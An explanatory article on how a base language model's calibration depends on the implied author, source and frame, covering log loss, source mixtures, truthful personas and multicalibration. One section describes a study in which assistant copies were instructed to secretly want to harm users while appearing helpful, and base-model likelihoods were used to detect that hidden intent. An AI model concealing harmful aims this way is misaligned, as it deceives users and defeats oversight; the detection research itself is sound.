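# How a base language model's calibration depends on the implied author, the source and the fictional frame

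## What is a base model's probability a probability of?

A base model is a language model that has learned only to predict how existing text continues. Companies turn base models into chat assistants through post-training, which teaches them to follow instructions and answer questions. Given some text, a base model assigns a probability to each possible continuation, and that probability depends on what kind of document the text seems to come from. The same statement can be unlikely in an encyclopedia, as likely as not on a web forum and very likely in a novel.

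Researchers often treat a base model's probability as the model's confidence that a claim is true. This sometimes works, but to see when, we have to specify exactly which event the probability describes.

### Next tokens, log loss and calibration

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands of entries. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) defines a language model as a conditional distribution over the next token, given the tokens so far. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (Chedid, 2026) uses the unfinished sentence "The Earth revolves around the" as an example. Given this text, a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. These probabilities add up to one, and a good model puts most of the total on "sun".

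The probability of a longer continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. If "bad" has probability 0.6, and "luck" has probability 0.9 after "bad", then "bad luck" has probability 0.54. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) applies this product rule to answers of several tokens and notes that the probabilities of the answers on a list can add up to less than one, because other text might come next instead.

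During training the model works through a huge corpus of web pages, books, papers and code. At each position it produces its probabilities. The training procedure then checks which token the writer in fact put there and charges a penalty called the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. With logarithms to base 2, which make the unit a bit, a probability of 0.8 on the right token costs 0.32 bits, 0.5 costs 1 bit, and 0.05 costs 4.3 bits. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, writes the quantity that training drives down as

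L(θ) = −(1/N) × Σ log P_θ(x_t | x_<t)

In this formula, θ is the model's parameters (its billions of adjustable numbers), x_t is the token at position t, x_<t is everything before it, and the sum runs over every position in each of N passages. After each batch of text, training adjusts θ slightly in the direction that lowers L.

Log loss is lowest on average when the probabilities are correct. If half of all passages continue in a certain way, a forecast of 0.5 has an average loss of 1 bit, while an overconfident forecast of 0.9 has an average loss of 1.74 bits. This pushes a model towards calibration, meaning that its probabilities match frequencies, so about 70% of the things it gives a 70% probability occur. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) cites strong evidence that base models are typically calibrated for the next token.

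### Calibrated to the text, calibrated to the facts

The definition of calibration does not specify which event the probability refers to. Aboulalaâ points out that for a base model, the event is that a particular token comes next, which is different from the resulting assertion being true. The formula for L contains only the model's probabilities and the corpus, with no term that refers to the world, so high probability means, in Aboulalaâ's words, "typical, not correct".

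So there are two standards, and a model can meet one while failing the other. Its probabilities are *calibrated to the text* if they match how often documents of that kind continue in that way, and *calibrated to the facts* if they match how often the claims are true. Aboulalaâ also cites a theorem by Kalai and Vempala that supports the distinction. They proved that a calibrated model must make things up at a rate at least on the order of the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. The bound holds regardless of the model's architecture or the quality of the data.

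Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) argue in *Position* that training on better text would not necessarily close the gap, because a good textbook deliberately includes wrong answers and then explains the mistakes. They found such passages in a real training corpus, including one on a common mistake in applying supply and demand. A base model that continues "Question: … Answer:" with a wrong option and a note on why it is wrong may be predicting the textbook very well.

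The distinction also separates two kinds of error that a base model makes. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) asked GPT-3, a base model that OpenAI released in 2020, "What is 1241 × 123?" It answered 14812, but the product is 152,643. This isn't a popular misconception, so GPT-3 probably hadn't learned multiplication well enough, and a closer fit to the training text would help. They also asked what happens if you smash a mirror. The largest GPT-3 answered that you will have seven years of bad luck, while the next size down answered that the mirror would shatter into a million pieces. Lin and colleagues call a false answer like the one about bad luck an *imitative falsehood*: it has high likelihood on the training text, so a closer fit to the text should make it more common. This argument doesn't depend on the comparison of sizes, which is weaker evidence than it looks because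 they dropped many candidate questions that the largest GPT-3 consistently got right.

### A mixture of sources

A corpus pools text from writers who disagree. Andreas built a toy version, an encyclopedia with equal numbers of three types of contributor. A-types believe one set of propositions, B-types believe another, and O-types believe everything in both sets, even where the two contradict each other. One contributor writes each article. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 of these articles, without authorship labels, and then sampled new ones from it. Of the samples, 31% fitted an A-type author, 33% a B-type, and the remaining 36% only an O-type, which roughly matches the mix of contributors. Andreas concludes that there is no reason to expect a model of such a corpus, taken as a whole, to hold a belief about any given proposition. The beliefs belong to the individual writers the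 model imitates in context.

The probability of a continuation is then an average over possible writers:

P(next | text) = Σ_s P(s | text) × P(next | s, text)

"Text" is everything so far, including headings, and "next" is a candidate continuation. The variable s ranges over the possible *sources*, meaning the publications, sites or people the text might come from. The same formula applies if we divide the corpus more coarsely, by *frame* (the kind of document and speaker that the text implies), or more finely, by *implied author* (the writer, with particular beliefs and competence, whom the text makes probable).

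P(s | text), the weight of source s, is the probability that the text so far came from s. By Bayes' rule, it is proportional to how common s is in the corpus, multiplied by the probability that s would write this text. P(next | s, text) is the probability that s, having written this text, would continue in this way. It still depends on the text, because a novelist who has just introduced a sceptical physicist will continue differently from one who has introduced a fortune-teller. The sum is the average of the sources' predictions, weighted by P(s | text).

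Chedid calls the formula by its usual name, Bayesian model averaging. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) uses an integral instead of the sum and a hidden "concept" instead of the source. Its example of a concept is the Wikipedia biography, which tends to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation.

The formula is an identity of probability theory that holds for any way of dividing the corpus into sources, so we cannot learn from it what happens inside a network. It describes an ideal predictor, and Xie and colleagues assume that the model fits the training distribution exactly. Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, show that when sequences come from known families of random processes, the mixture prediction uniquely minimises expected log loss. To see how close real networks come to this ideal,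 they trained small transformers (the network design behind current language models) on unlabelled sequences from three such families and calculated the ideal prediction for comparison. After four tokens, the average loss of their four-layer networks exceeded the ideal by about 0.005 bits in one run and 0.003 in another.

That is very close, but the setting is a toy one, with 64 symbols and at most 26 million parameters, and nobody can write down the families from which the internet's text is drawn. Feder and Urbanke also warn that "agreement in loss does not establish posterior computation." A network might arrive at the right number without internally representing a list of sources or their weights.

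### The broken mirror

One example is the prompt "If you break a mirror, you will have" with the continuation "seven years of bad luck". The example assumes that there are only three sources and that adding an encyclopedia-style heading above the prompt shifts their weights. All the numbers below are invented.

| Source | Probability of "seven years of bad luck" | Weight, no heading | Contribution | Weight, with heading | Contribution |
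|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.010 | 0.90 | 0.045 |
| Forum | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.08 | 0.040 |
| Novel | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.240 | 0.02 | 0.016 |
| Total | | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | about 0.10 |

The model should give the continuation a probability of 0.50 without the heading and about 0.10 with it. The heading changes only the weights on the three kinds of source, not the facts about mirrors or how encyclopedias, forums and novels write about them. By Bayes' rule, a shift of this size requires the heading to be about 28 times as likely to appear above this sentence in an encyclopedia as on a forum, and about 68 times as likely as in a novel. Those ratios don't seem too high for the title line of a reference article.

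Both figures can be calibrated to the text. On the invented numbers, 1,000 documents that contain the prompt with no heading include 200 encyclopedia articles, 500 forum posts and 300 novels. The superstition follows the prompt in 10 of the articles, 250 of the posts and 240 of the novels. That makes 500 in 1,000, which matches the forecast of 0.50. In 1,000 documents that have the heading, the superstition follows in 45 of 900 articles, 40 of 80 posts and 16 of 20 novels. That makes 101 in 1,000, which matches the forecast of about 0.10. Breaking a mirror does not cause seven years of bad luck, so a forecast calibrated to the facts would be close to zero with or without the heading.

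Suppose a model gave this phrase a probability of 0.01 without the heading, because the superstition is false. If we treat the prediction as a choice between this phrase and anything else, the model's log loss would average 3.3 bits per document, against 1 bit for a model that gives 0.50. Further training would push its probability back up, because log loss penalises scepticism that the writers in the corpus do not share.

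Training does reward knowing who is writing. A predictor that could always tell the three sources apart would have a loss of only 0.77 bits per document on the same prompt. Clues about the source can therefore reduce the loss, and there is good experimental evidence that models use them. The continuation also provides clues. After "seven years of bad luck", the weights become 0.02 for the encyclopedia, 0.50 for the forum and 0.48 for the novel, so the text that follows should sound even less like an encyclopedia.

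### When the number can stand in for truth

Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Truth in Contrast* that calculating the probability that a claim is true from its likelihood takes another application of Bayes' rule. This requires knowing how likely the claim would be among factual statements, how likely it would be among non-factual ones, and how common factual statements are. The raw likelihood supplies none of these separately, and it also varies with things unrelated to truth, such as how common the words are. Srey and colleagues therefore had models score each claim twice, once after a description of factual statements and once after a description of non-factual ones, and took the difference of the logarithms, which cancels anything that inflates both scores equally.

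In English, this contrast ranked a random true statement above a random false one about 78% of the time, compared with 73% for the plain likelihood of the claim. In Hindi, the contrast did so 58% of the time, where chance is 50%. The correction therefore helps modestly. It also relies on frames itself, since a description of factual statements is also text that implies a kind of document.

Another difficulty is that a claim's probability is split among its possible wordings, such as "seven years of bad luck" and "bad luck for seven years". To account for this, Nakkiran and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. They tested base models on trivia and mathematics questions. When the models answered directly, in a phrase or a sentence, confidence nearly always matched accuracy, so a model that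 was 70% confident was right about 70% of the time.

This appears to be calibration to the facts, from models that were never trained for it. It is consistent with the view of Aboulalaâ, who denies only that calibration on tokens guarantees anything about truth. Every prompt in the experiment opened with five worked examples, and after five correctly answered quiz questions, the sixth answer on a page is presumably usually right too, so the typical continuation is mostly the true one. Similarly, Nakkiran and colleagues' theory requires the model to be well fitted on the quiz questions in particular, which they consider plausible if such material makes up a reasonably sized part of the training text. The mirror prompt, by contrast, has no worked examples, and half of the documents that contain it go on to repeat the superstition.

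## How does the model infer who is writing?

An ideal predictor would infer the source of a text with Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds. Suppose that among the documents that could contain a certain passage, there is one encyclopedia article for every four documents of other kinds. The prior odds that the passage comes from an encyclopedia are then 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. A heading that is 20 times as likely in an encyclopedia as elsewhere multiplies these odds by 20, which makes them 5 to 1, a probability of 83%. If the next sentence contains "lol", and "lol" is ten times as likely elsewhere, the odds fall to 5 to 10, a probability of 33%.

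On a logarithmic scale, the multiplications become additions. In bits, the prior is −2 and the heading adds 4.3, which gives a total of 2.3 bits, or odds of 5 to 1. But each ratio has to take the earlier text as given. An impersonal tone is usually good evidence for an encyclopedia, but it is weaker evidence below an encyclopedia-style heading, because the other documents with such headings, like textbooks, are mostly impersonal too. A predictor that ignored this would count the same evidence twice and become overconfident about who is writing.

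### What gives a writer away

Headings and layout are the most obvious cues. In an example from Xie and colleagues, the prompt consists of "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and the unfinished "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 ranks "Polish" first, although the prompt contains no instruction to name nationalities. The sequence of names and nationalities resembles a set of Wikipedia biographies closely enough for GPT-3 to infer the task.

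Style is another cue that affects a language model's probabilities. In *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (2025), Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues used a model's log-probabilities to measure how well the style of one text carries over to another, and judged from this whether the same person wrote both. This worked substantially better than prompting models of similar size for an answer, and it improved with model size.

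A model can also infer who is writing from the claims already in the text. Andreas imagines a model that has by chance produced the words "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". To continue plausibly, the model has to predict what else someone who believes this would believe, even though very few documents in the corpus express that view. Errors are also evidence about the writer. A page that has just named Sydney as the capital of Australia probably has a careless writer, so a good predictor should assign a higher probability to further mistakes.

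A question that presupposes something false can be evidence about the writer. Einstein did not fail maths at school, and people who know this seldom ask why he did. A page that contains the question is therefore more likely than most to go on to explain the failure as if it had happened.

### Finding the author inside the network

Andreas's toy encyclopedia shows what this inference looks like in a network. Its writers were A-types, B-types and O-types in equal numbers, and the O-types believed everything that the other two did. Each article was a list of ten propositions. A small recurrent network read the text token by token and carried forward a hidden state, a list of 512 numbers that summarised the text so far.

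Andreas fitted a linear classifier to predict the type of each article's author from the hidden state at the fifth token. It was right on 98% of new articles, which is probably close to the best possible result. This estimate assumes that the two sets of propositions do not overlap, that each token is one proposition and that authors pick evenly from what they believe. An ideal reader would then go wrong only when an O-type author opens with five propositions from the same set. This happens in one O-type article in 16, so the ideal reader would also identify about 98% of authors.

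A classifier can find information that the network never uses, so Andreas also changed the hidden state to see how the output changed. Starting the network from the average hidden state of A-type articles made it generate A-type propositions 89% of the time and O-type propositions the rest of the time. The part of the state that identifies the author therefore also affects what the network writes.

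Andreas describes a similar result with real text. Radford and colleagues (2017) trained a recurrent network on 82 million Amazon product reviews without their star ratings. A single unit in the network tracked whether a reviewer liked the product, and it predicted positive and negative ratings with 92% accuracy. When they fixed that unit at its highest or lowest value, the network wrote favourable or unfavourable reviews.

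These experiments recover a writer's type or attitude, but Bayes' rule requires a whole distribution over writers. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) provides better evidence about distributions. It trained a transformer on sequences from an artificial process with three hidden states, for which Bayes' rule gives the exact probability of each state after any sequence. Those probabilities form a fractal when plotted, and a linear projection of the transformer's internal activations closely reproduced it. So next-token training can lead a network to represent the probabilities themselves, at least when there are only three possibilities.

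Large models infer the author less consistently. Andreas quotes a sample from a later version of GPT-3 that no coherent author would have written, in which the narrator says they never ate grilled cheese before their mother died and then recalls that she always made it for them as a child.

### A truthful type of author

If a model can infer an author's type, one useful type would be a writer who gets things right. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, propose that models learn this type because reliable sources share features, such as formality and agreement on facts. They call it a truthful *persona*, meaning a type of speaker whose manner and beliefs a model can reproduce. Their main experiments used Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned model, so the results are only indirect evidence about base models.

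Alpaca answered questions from TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that many people answer wrongly, and an automatic judge marked each answer as truthful or not. A linear probe, a simple classifier on the model's activations, was then trained to predict the mark from the question alone, before Alpaca began to answer. The probe's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, peaked at about 65% in layer 17. The score was at chance on the instruction that preceded every question, rose as the model processed more of the question, and improved only a little when the probe could also use the answer.

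The effect is real but modest. The same judge rated Alpaca's answers truthful on 39% of a set of test questions, so always predicting a false answer would be right about 61% of the time. The probe's accuracy was at most about 70%.

In a second experiment, Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca on true answers to some TruthfulQA questions and tested it on others that were factually unrelated. For example, knowing that blood type doesn't influence personality does not help a model answer whether one day's weather reflects the climate.

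| Training | Truthful answers, automatic judge | Truthful answers, human judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 32% |
| True answers to other questions | 74% | 58% |
| False answers to other questions | 10% | 7% |
| Ordinary trivia (TriviaQA) | 24% | 15% |
| Ordinary search questions (MS MARCO) | 38% | 21% |

The controls in the last two rows show that practice at answering questions does not explain the gain. The improvement also appeared in entire categories that the training left out, and a fifth of the questions was enough to produce it. The training seems to select a type of speaker more than it teaches facts.

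However, Joshi and colleagues point out that many TruthfulQA questions contain false presuppositions and that "no" is often the right answer, so Alpaca may partly have learned to contradict the questioner. Their results on a second set of 83 questions about misconceptions do little to rule out this explanation. Training on true answers raised truthfulness on these questions from 54% to 59%, with a margin of error of about 10 points on each figure. Training on false answers had a clearer effect, lowering it to 31%.

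In their third experiment, Joshi and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial arithmetic, where they could control who told the truth. Every equation began with the name of the agent who wrote it. Each operator had a true and a false meaning, so the same symbol applied to 3 and 2 might give 5 if it truly meant addition and 1 if an agent took it for subtraction. Four of the seven agents never used one of the four operators in training, and the experiment tested how the models would complete those agents' equations with it.

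In one version of this world, two of the other three agents were reliable on every operator and the third was unreliable on every operator. The model then favoured the true answer for a new agent who had been reliable on the first three operators and the false answer for one who had been unreliable on them. In the other version, the three agents were each reliable on only two of the four operators, with little overlap. The probability of the true answer no longer followed the new agents' reliability. The model even favoured the false answer for the most reliable new agent, because the agent with the most similar record used the false meaning of the missing operator.

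That second result agrees with Bayes' rule. In a corpus where nobody is reliable in general, the fact that a writer is right about three things is no evidence that they are right about a fourth. A model can therefore learn a general "truthful author" only if the corpus contains writers who are truthful across subjects and have something recognisable in common. Recognition was easy in the arithmetic world because every equation named its agent, whereas a model of real text usually has to infer who is writing.

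Joshi and colleagues also looked at how the model produces its answer. In the first version of the world, probes at the equals sign recovered the true answer at least 92% of the time and the false answer at least 79% of the time, whichever kind of agent was writing. For unrelated control answers, the figures were about 46% and 25%. This suggests that the small model computes both answers and then outputs the one that fits the author.

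### How closely do models follow Bayes' rule?

Xie and colleagues regard in-context learning, which is learning a task from examples in the prompt, as the same kind of inference. Each example is evidence about the hidden concept behind the document. If every example favours the right concept by 2 to 1 and the examples are independent, ten together favour it by 1,024 to 1. Xie and colleagues proved that with enough examples the right concept comes to outweigh the others, provided that each example contains more information about the concept than the prompt's odd format destroys. The format is odd because a real biography hardly ever goes straight from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", as a prompt listing people's nationalities might.

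Evidence seems to accumulate more slowly in practice. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 example exchanges in which the assistant answered questions as, say, a narcissist or a moral nihilist would. They then measured how likely the model was to answer the next question in character. Their formula for the log odds of the persona is

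log odds = b + a·m + γ·N^(1−α)

Here b is the prior, N is the number of examples and γ is the strength of a single example. The exponent α makes each further example count for less. If α were 0.5, ten examples that each favour the persona by 2 to 1 would give odds of only about 9 to 1, instead of 1,024 to 1. The term a·m describes activation steering, in which researchers add a fixed vector, scaled by m, to the model's internal activations. Steering shifts the log odds by the same amount regardless of the prompt, so it acts like a change in the prior.

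The formula gives an S-shaped curve when converted to probabilities. The probability of the persona appearing hardly rises at first, climbs steeply over a fairly small number of further examples and then levels off. The formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's behaviour at steering strengths left out of the fitting. This is an impressive fit, but Bigelow and colleagues fitted four free parameters to averages over many prompts and considered only two alternatives at a time, the persona and its absence. The model was also post-trained. The result supports the claim that the model's behaviour follows the general shape of Bayesian updating, but it doesn't show that the model updates by the correct amount on each piece of evidence.

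Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, argue that in-context learning is not Bayesian. They test models on data whose order carries no information, such as the outcomes of patients in a drug trial. Suppose a Bayesian model has seen 50 patients and generates the next 20 itself. The generated patients add no information, so its average forecast for the patient after those should equal its forecast for patient 51. In tests of this kind on Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using synthetic data, the forecasts stayed the same over short runs of generated data but drifted over longer ones. A narrower conclusion than theirs seems safer, because order matters in most documents, and a model could be Bayesian about documents while failing to treat a list of numbers as unordered.

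Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test on base models in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*. For novelists, one of their ten categories, they measured how probable a model finds "My favourite author is Jane Austen" compared with the same sentence about Shakespeare, before and after the speaker says "I prefer reading social observers." They also measured how probable that remark is after each of the two sentences. Bayes' rule specifies how these probabilities should be related.

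The models came from five families and had up to 14 billion parameters. Their updates correlated with those Bayes' rule requires, and the correlation rose with size, from 0.48 for a small GPT-2 to 0.74 for the largest Qwen 2.5. But the updates were too small, with log odds changing by only 30% to 48% of the required amount (46% for Llama 3.1 8B). If the 46% figure applied to the heading in the opening example, evidence of 20 to 1 would count as only about 4 to 1, and the encyclopedia's probability would be about 50% instead of 83%.

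### Can we trust the likelihoods themselves?

Imran and colleagues took each model's own likelihoods as the standard, but those can be wrong too. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss* (Amram, 2026) tested such likelihoods on answers whose writers were known. The writers were copies of the assistant Olmo 3 7B Instruct with different hidden instructions. One copy was told that it secretly wanted to harm the user but should act helpfully, and another had no special instructions. Amram removed any answer that gave the instructions away. The Olmo base model then computed the log-probability of each remaining answer twice, once after a paragraph describing an assistant with that secret desire and once after a neutral description. The difference between the two should indicate which copy wrote the answer.

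The score from a single answer ranked a secretly harmful author above an ordinary one 62% of the time, and the summed scores of 30 answers did so 94% of the time. When Amram showed the assistant the two candidate instructions and asked which copy had written the answers, it chose correctly 36% of the time, which is worse than chance.

A score can rank well without giving accurate probabilities. Amram tested whether the odds implied by the score, such as 20 to 1, were accurate, and found that the base model overstated the evidence in every comparison where the test was informative. Correcting this required multiplying the log of the odds by a factor between 0.11 and 0.75, typically about 0.3. At 0.3, apparent odds of 20 to 1 correspond to about 2.5 to 1, which would give the encyclopedia in the opening example a probability of 38%. Scores summed over 30 answers sometimes also had a constant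 bias large enough to favor the wrong author.

Amram could correct the scores with labelled answers from the same model under the same pair of instructions. A correction from a different model or a different pair did not transfer reliably, and in one case it produced forecasts worse than a coin toss. So no general factor converts a base model's likelihoods into evidence about the author. These authors were assistants following instructions, and the factor may be different for human writers.

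The two findings may be connected. Imran and colleagues' models moved their odds by a third to a half as much as their likelihoods implied, and Amram's likelihoods typically provided about a third as much evidence as they appeared to. If base-model likelihoods generally exaggerate the evidence, models that appear to update too little may be adjusting for that exaggeration. This is speculative, since the two studies used different models and very different evidence.

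### An author, or only a topic or a style?

A probe that predicts truthful answers might be detecting the question's topic rather than an implied author. If Alpaca were better at economics than at stereotypes, for example, a probe that detected economics questions would do well. To check this, Joshi and colleagues tested the probe within each of the six largest question categories. It beat chance in five of them, so topic alone does not explain its accuracy, although its performance varied considerably between categories.

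They have less of an answer on style, and themselves suggest that the probe picks up the style of the question or its false presuppositions. Amram's experiments also suggest that the base model relies on style for some authors. Assistants told to love owls used "I" in 56% of their answers, compared with 4% for the ordinary assistant. The base model could tell the two apart about as well with a description of an eagle-lover or a train-lover as with one of an owl-lover. It could also distinguish owl-lovers from eagle-lovers, with a ranking accuracy of 82% over 30 answers. But when Amram told both never to mention their animal, and changed the descriptions to match, accuracy fell to 56%, which is not clearly better than chance. The secretly harmful and secretly friendly assistants are better evidence that the model detects something beyond general style, because it ranked them in the right order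 only when given descriptions of those two intentions.

An author's style can also vary in ordinary writing. A scientist, for example, writes differently in a journal and in a family group chat. *Consistent yet Contextual* (2026) therefore represents each author as a mixture of several styles. A probe that has learned only the journal style would fail to identify the same scientist in the chat, and it would misidentify a skilled imitator as the scientist. One precaution is to test a probe on sources that were not in its training data. *Represented but misread* (2026) does this for authorship probes in six model families, holding out whole groups of sources at a time so that a probe cannot succeed by memorising the quirks of particular sources.

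The toy experiments avoid the problem of style because their simulated authors all write in the same way. Andreas's contributors differ only in which propositions they assert, and the arithmetic agents differ only in their names and answers, so a network has to track what they believe to predict them correctly. In real text, beliefs and style usually go together, and training with log loss favors whichever is easier to detect. Style will often be enough to predict the next sentence, but it will mislead the model when an unreliable writer sounds like an encyclopedia.

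## Is the model calibrated for each source or only on average?

A model that cannot tell careless writers from careful ones can still be calibrated on average. Suppose a corpus contains equal numbers of quiz pages from two websites. The answer below a question is correct 90% of the time on the careful site and 50% of the time on the careless one. Each question has one wrong answer, which appears on the remaining pages. A model that has learned both answers but cannot tell the sites apart should give the correct one a probability of 0.7 on every page. The correct answer follows 70% of the questions in the corpus, so this forecast is perfectly calibrated overall, but it is 20 points too low on the careful site and 20 points too high on the careless one.

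These errors cancel in the average, but they still increase the log loss. With natural logarithms, which make the unit a nat (about 1.44 bits), a forecast of 0.7 on both sites costs

−(0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.3 × ln 0.3) = 0.611 nats per question.

A model that gave a probability of 0.9 on the careful site and 0.5 on the careless one would have a loss of 0.325 nats on the first and 0.693 on the second, an average of 0.509. Training therefore rewards a model for telling the sites apart, if the text contains clues to which site it came from.

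Clues about a source are usually imperfect. Suppose the page layout points to the right site 80% of the time. The best forecast is then 0.82 when the layout suggests the careful site and 0.58 when it suggests the careless one.

| What the model can recognise | Average forecast, careful site (90% correct) | Average forecast, careless site (50% correct) | Log loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.611 |
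| A layout that is right 80% of the time | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.576 |
| The site itself | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.509 |

With the imperfect clue, the model is calibrated for each layout, since the correct answer follows 82% of the questions that get a forecast of 0.82. For each site, it is still off by 13 points. Further training cannot remove this error, because a model can be calibrated by source only as far as the text identifies the source.

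How much a model lowers its loss by telling sources apart also depends on how common each source is. If the careless site supplied only 1% of the pages, a single forecast of about 0.90 would be nearly perfect for the careful site and 40 percentage points too high for the careless one. Telling the two apart would lower the average loss by only 0.005 nats per question. A model can therefore come very close to the lowest possible loss on its corpus and still be badly miscalibrated on a rare source.

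### Calibration within many groups

Calibration within many groups at once is called *multicalibration*, which Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues introduced in a 2018 paper of that name. It requires that, for every group on a chosen list and every forecast v, the event happens in about a fraction v of the group's cases that receive that forecast. The groups can overlap, so a page might count as a quiz page, a page from the careless site and a page about medicine. The forecast of 0.7 is calibrated on average, but it isn't multicalibrated if the list includes either site.

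The list can't include every group. The pages that happen to have wrong answers are also a group, and calibration on that group would require giving the correct answer a probability of zero on every page in it. The paper's subtitle therefore limits the guarantee to "computationally-identifiable" groups, which are roughly those that a feasible computation can pick out from the available information. For a language model, that information is the text so far.

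### Why training on tokens might calibrate answers

Training on log loss doesn't explicitly require a model to be calibrated on answers, let alone on answers from each source. Nakkiran and colleagues, whose experiments on trivia and mathematics gave the clearest evidence of calibration to the facts, also propose an explanation of how it arises that is part theorem and part conjecture.

As in their experiments, wordings with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", count as one answer. The model's probability for a meaning is the sum over all its wordings:

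P(meaning k | question) = Σ P(answer z | question), over all answers z that mean k

The model's confidence is the largest of these sums, and its answer counts as correct if the meaning with that sum matches the reference answer.

Suppose the model is correct only 60% of the time on questions where it is 70% confident. We could correct this by multiplying the probability of every wording of the top answer by about 0.64 on those questions, then rescaling all the probabilities to add up to one. This would lower the confidence to 60% and reduce the expected log loss by about 0.023 nats per question. A model with this kind of miscalibration has therefore missed an easy improvement.

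Nakkiran and colleagues prove that, for any way of grouping answers and any set of questions, a model is perfectly calibrated on that set if and only if no correction that depends only on its confidence would lower its loss there. They call the absence of such a correction *local loss optimality*. In their proof, the slope of the loss with no correction applied is the confidence minus the accuracy at each level of confidence, so it is zero when the two are equal. The loss is convex (bowl-shaped) in the size of the correction, so if the slope is zero at zero correction, no correction would lower the loss.

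Local loss optimality is a weak requirement. The model that gives 0.7 on both quiz sites meets it over the whole corpus, because applying the same correction to every forecast of 0.7 cannot reduce its loss.

Nakkiran and colleagues then assume that pretraining leaves no improvements that the base model could easily have learned. This seems plausible, since developers monitor the loss on unseen text and stop training before it rises. Błasiok and colleagues (2024) proved a related theorem, which shows that if small networks can represent a family of corrections, minimising loss over somewhat larger networks removes any gain from those corrections. The theorem supports the assumption but does not establish it for real language models.

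Corrections to confidence also have to be easy to learn. This isn't obvious, because the model writes one token at a time. To make "Paris" less likely as the final answer, it has to adjust how likely it is to write each first word, and the right adjustment depends on the probability that an answer beginning with that word will mean "Paris". Nakkiran and colleagues prove that if these probabilities are available at every step, a small circuit can calculate the corrected next-token probabilities. So a network could represent the correction, but the proof doesn't show that training would find it.

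These steps give the testable prediction that a base model should be calibrated on familiar kinds of questions if it can predict, before it writes anything, how its own answers will be distributed over meanings. It doesn't have to know which answer is correct.

### From the whole corpus to each part of it

The theorem applies to one set of questions at a time, so local loss optimality on the whole training corpus is not enough, as Nakkiran and colleagues note in a footnote. The model has to be locally optimal on each set they test. They assume that it is if the corpus contains enough material of that kind. The amount matters because a 40-point error on the quiz site that supplied 1% of the pages would hardly raise the loss on the whole corpus.

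In an appendix, Nakkiran and colleagues connect this problem to multicalibration. Suppose the corpus mixes separate parts. A model is calibrated on each of two parts exactly when no correction lowers its loss, even one that depends on which part the question comes from. They state this result without working out the details. By the same informal reasoning as before, they expect calibration on both parts if the model can easily predict its own answers and identify which part a question comes from.

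They think the second condition probably holds in their experiments, because their question sets are easy to tell apart. Human sources vary more in how easy they are to distinguish. An encyclopedia article and a forum thread usually differ in layout and tone, but two news sites might share a style and have very different standards of fact-checking. The theory therefore gives us reason to expect separate calibration for the encyclopedia and the forum, but much less reason to expect it for the two news sites.

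### What base models do on questions

Nakkiran and colleagues ran over 650 evaluations, each combining a model, a question set and a style of answer. The models came from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families and had between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. Some were post-trained, and many of those were overconfident. The four question sets were TriviaQA (trivia), SimpleQA (factual questions chosen to be hard for earlier GPT models), GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition-level mathematics). The researchers took up to 10,000 questions from each set.

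Base models were well calibrated on direct answers regardless of size, even with a billion parameters or fewer. More accurate models were not noticeably better calibrated. This makes sense because a weak model can be calibrated by spreading its probability over many answers.

Nakkiran and colleagues measured calibration on each question set separately, so overconfidence on hard trivia could not cancel out underconfidence on word problems. The base models adjusted their confidence to the kind of question. Errors could still cancel within a set, for example between sports and history questions in TriviaQA.

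Base models became underconfident on mathematics problems when they wrote out their reasoning before answering, although the same models were calibrated when they answered immediately. On GSM8K, the most common of the 50 sampled answers was almost always correct, but it often made up only a modest share of the samples. For instance, if 30 samples reach the right answer and the other 20 are spread across different wrong answers, the confidence is 60%, while the accuracy on such questions is close to 100%.

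The theory predicts this failure, because a model usually cannot predict the result of a long calculation at the start. Nakkiran and colleagues tested that explanation on GSM8K with five sizes of Qwen 2.5 and the three answer styles. For each of the 15 combinations, they trained a small add-on to the model to give immediately the answers that the original model would eventually reach. In the combinations with written-out reasoning, the add-on did badly and the original model was poorly calibrated. The same was true of the smallest model when it answered in full sentences, which suggests that calibration depends on how well the model can predict its own answers, and not only on whether it writes out its reasoning. However, all 15 combinations come from one model family and one question set.

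### A test inside one frame

In all these experiments, the five worked examples at the start of the prompt were evidence about the writer as well as the format. Such evidence can be strong. In the case of the two quiz sites, a correct answer is 1.8 times as likely on the careful site as on the careless one, so five correct answers in a row favour the careful site by about 19 to 1 if the answers are independent. A model that started at even odds should then give the careful site a weight of 95% and raise its probability that the next answer is correct from 0.70 to 0.88. A test with these prompts would hardly measure the model's calibration on the careless site, so a model that is badly miscalibrated there could still do well.

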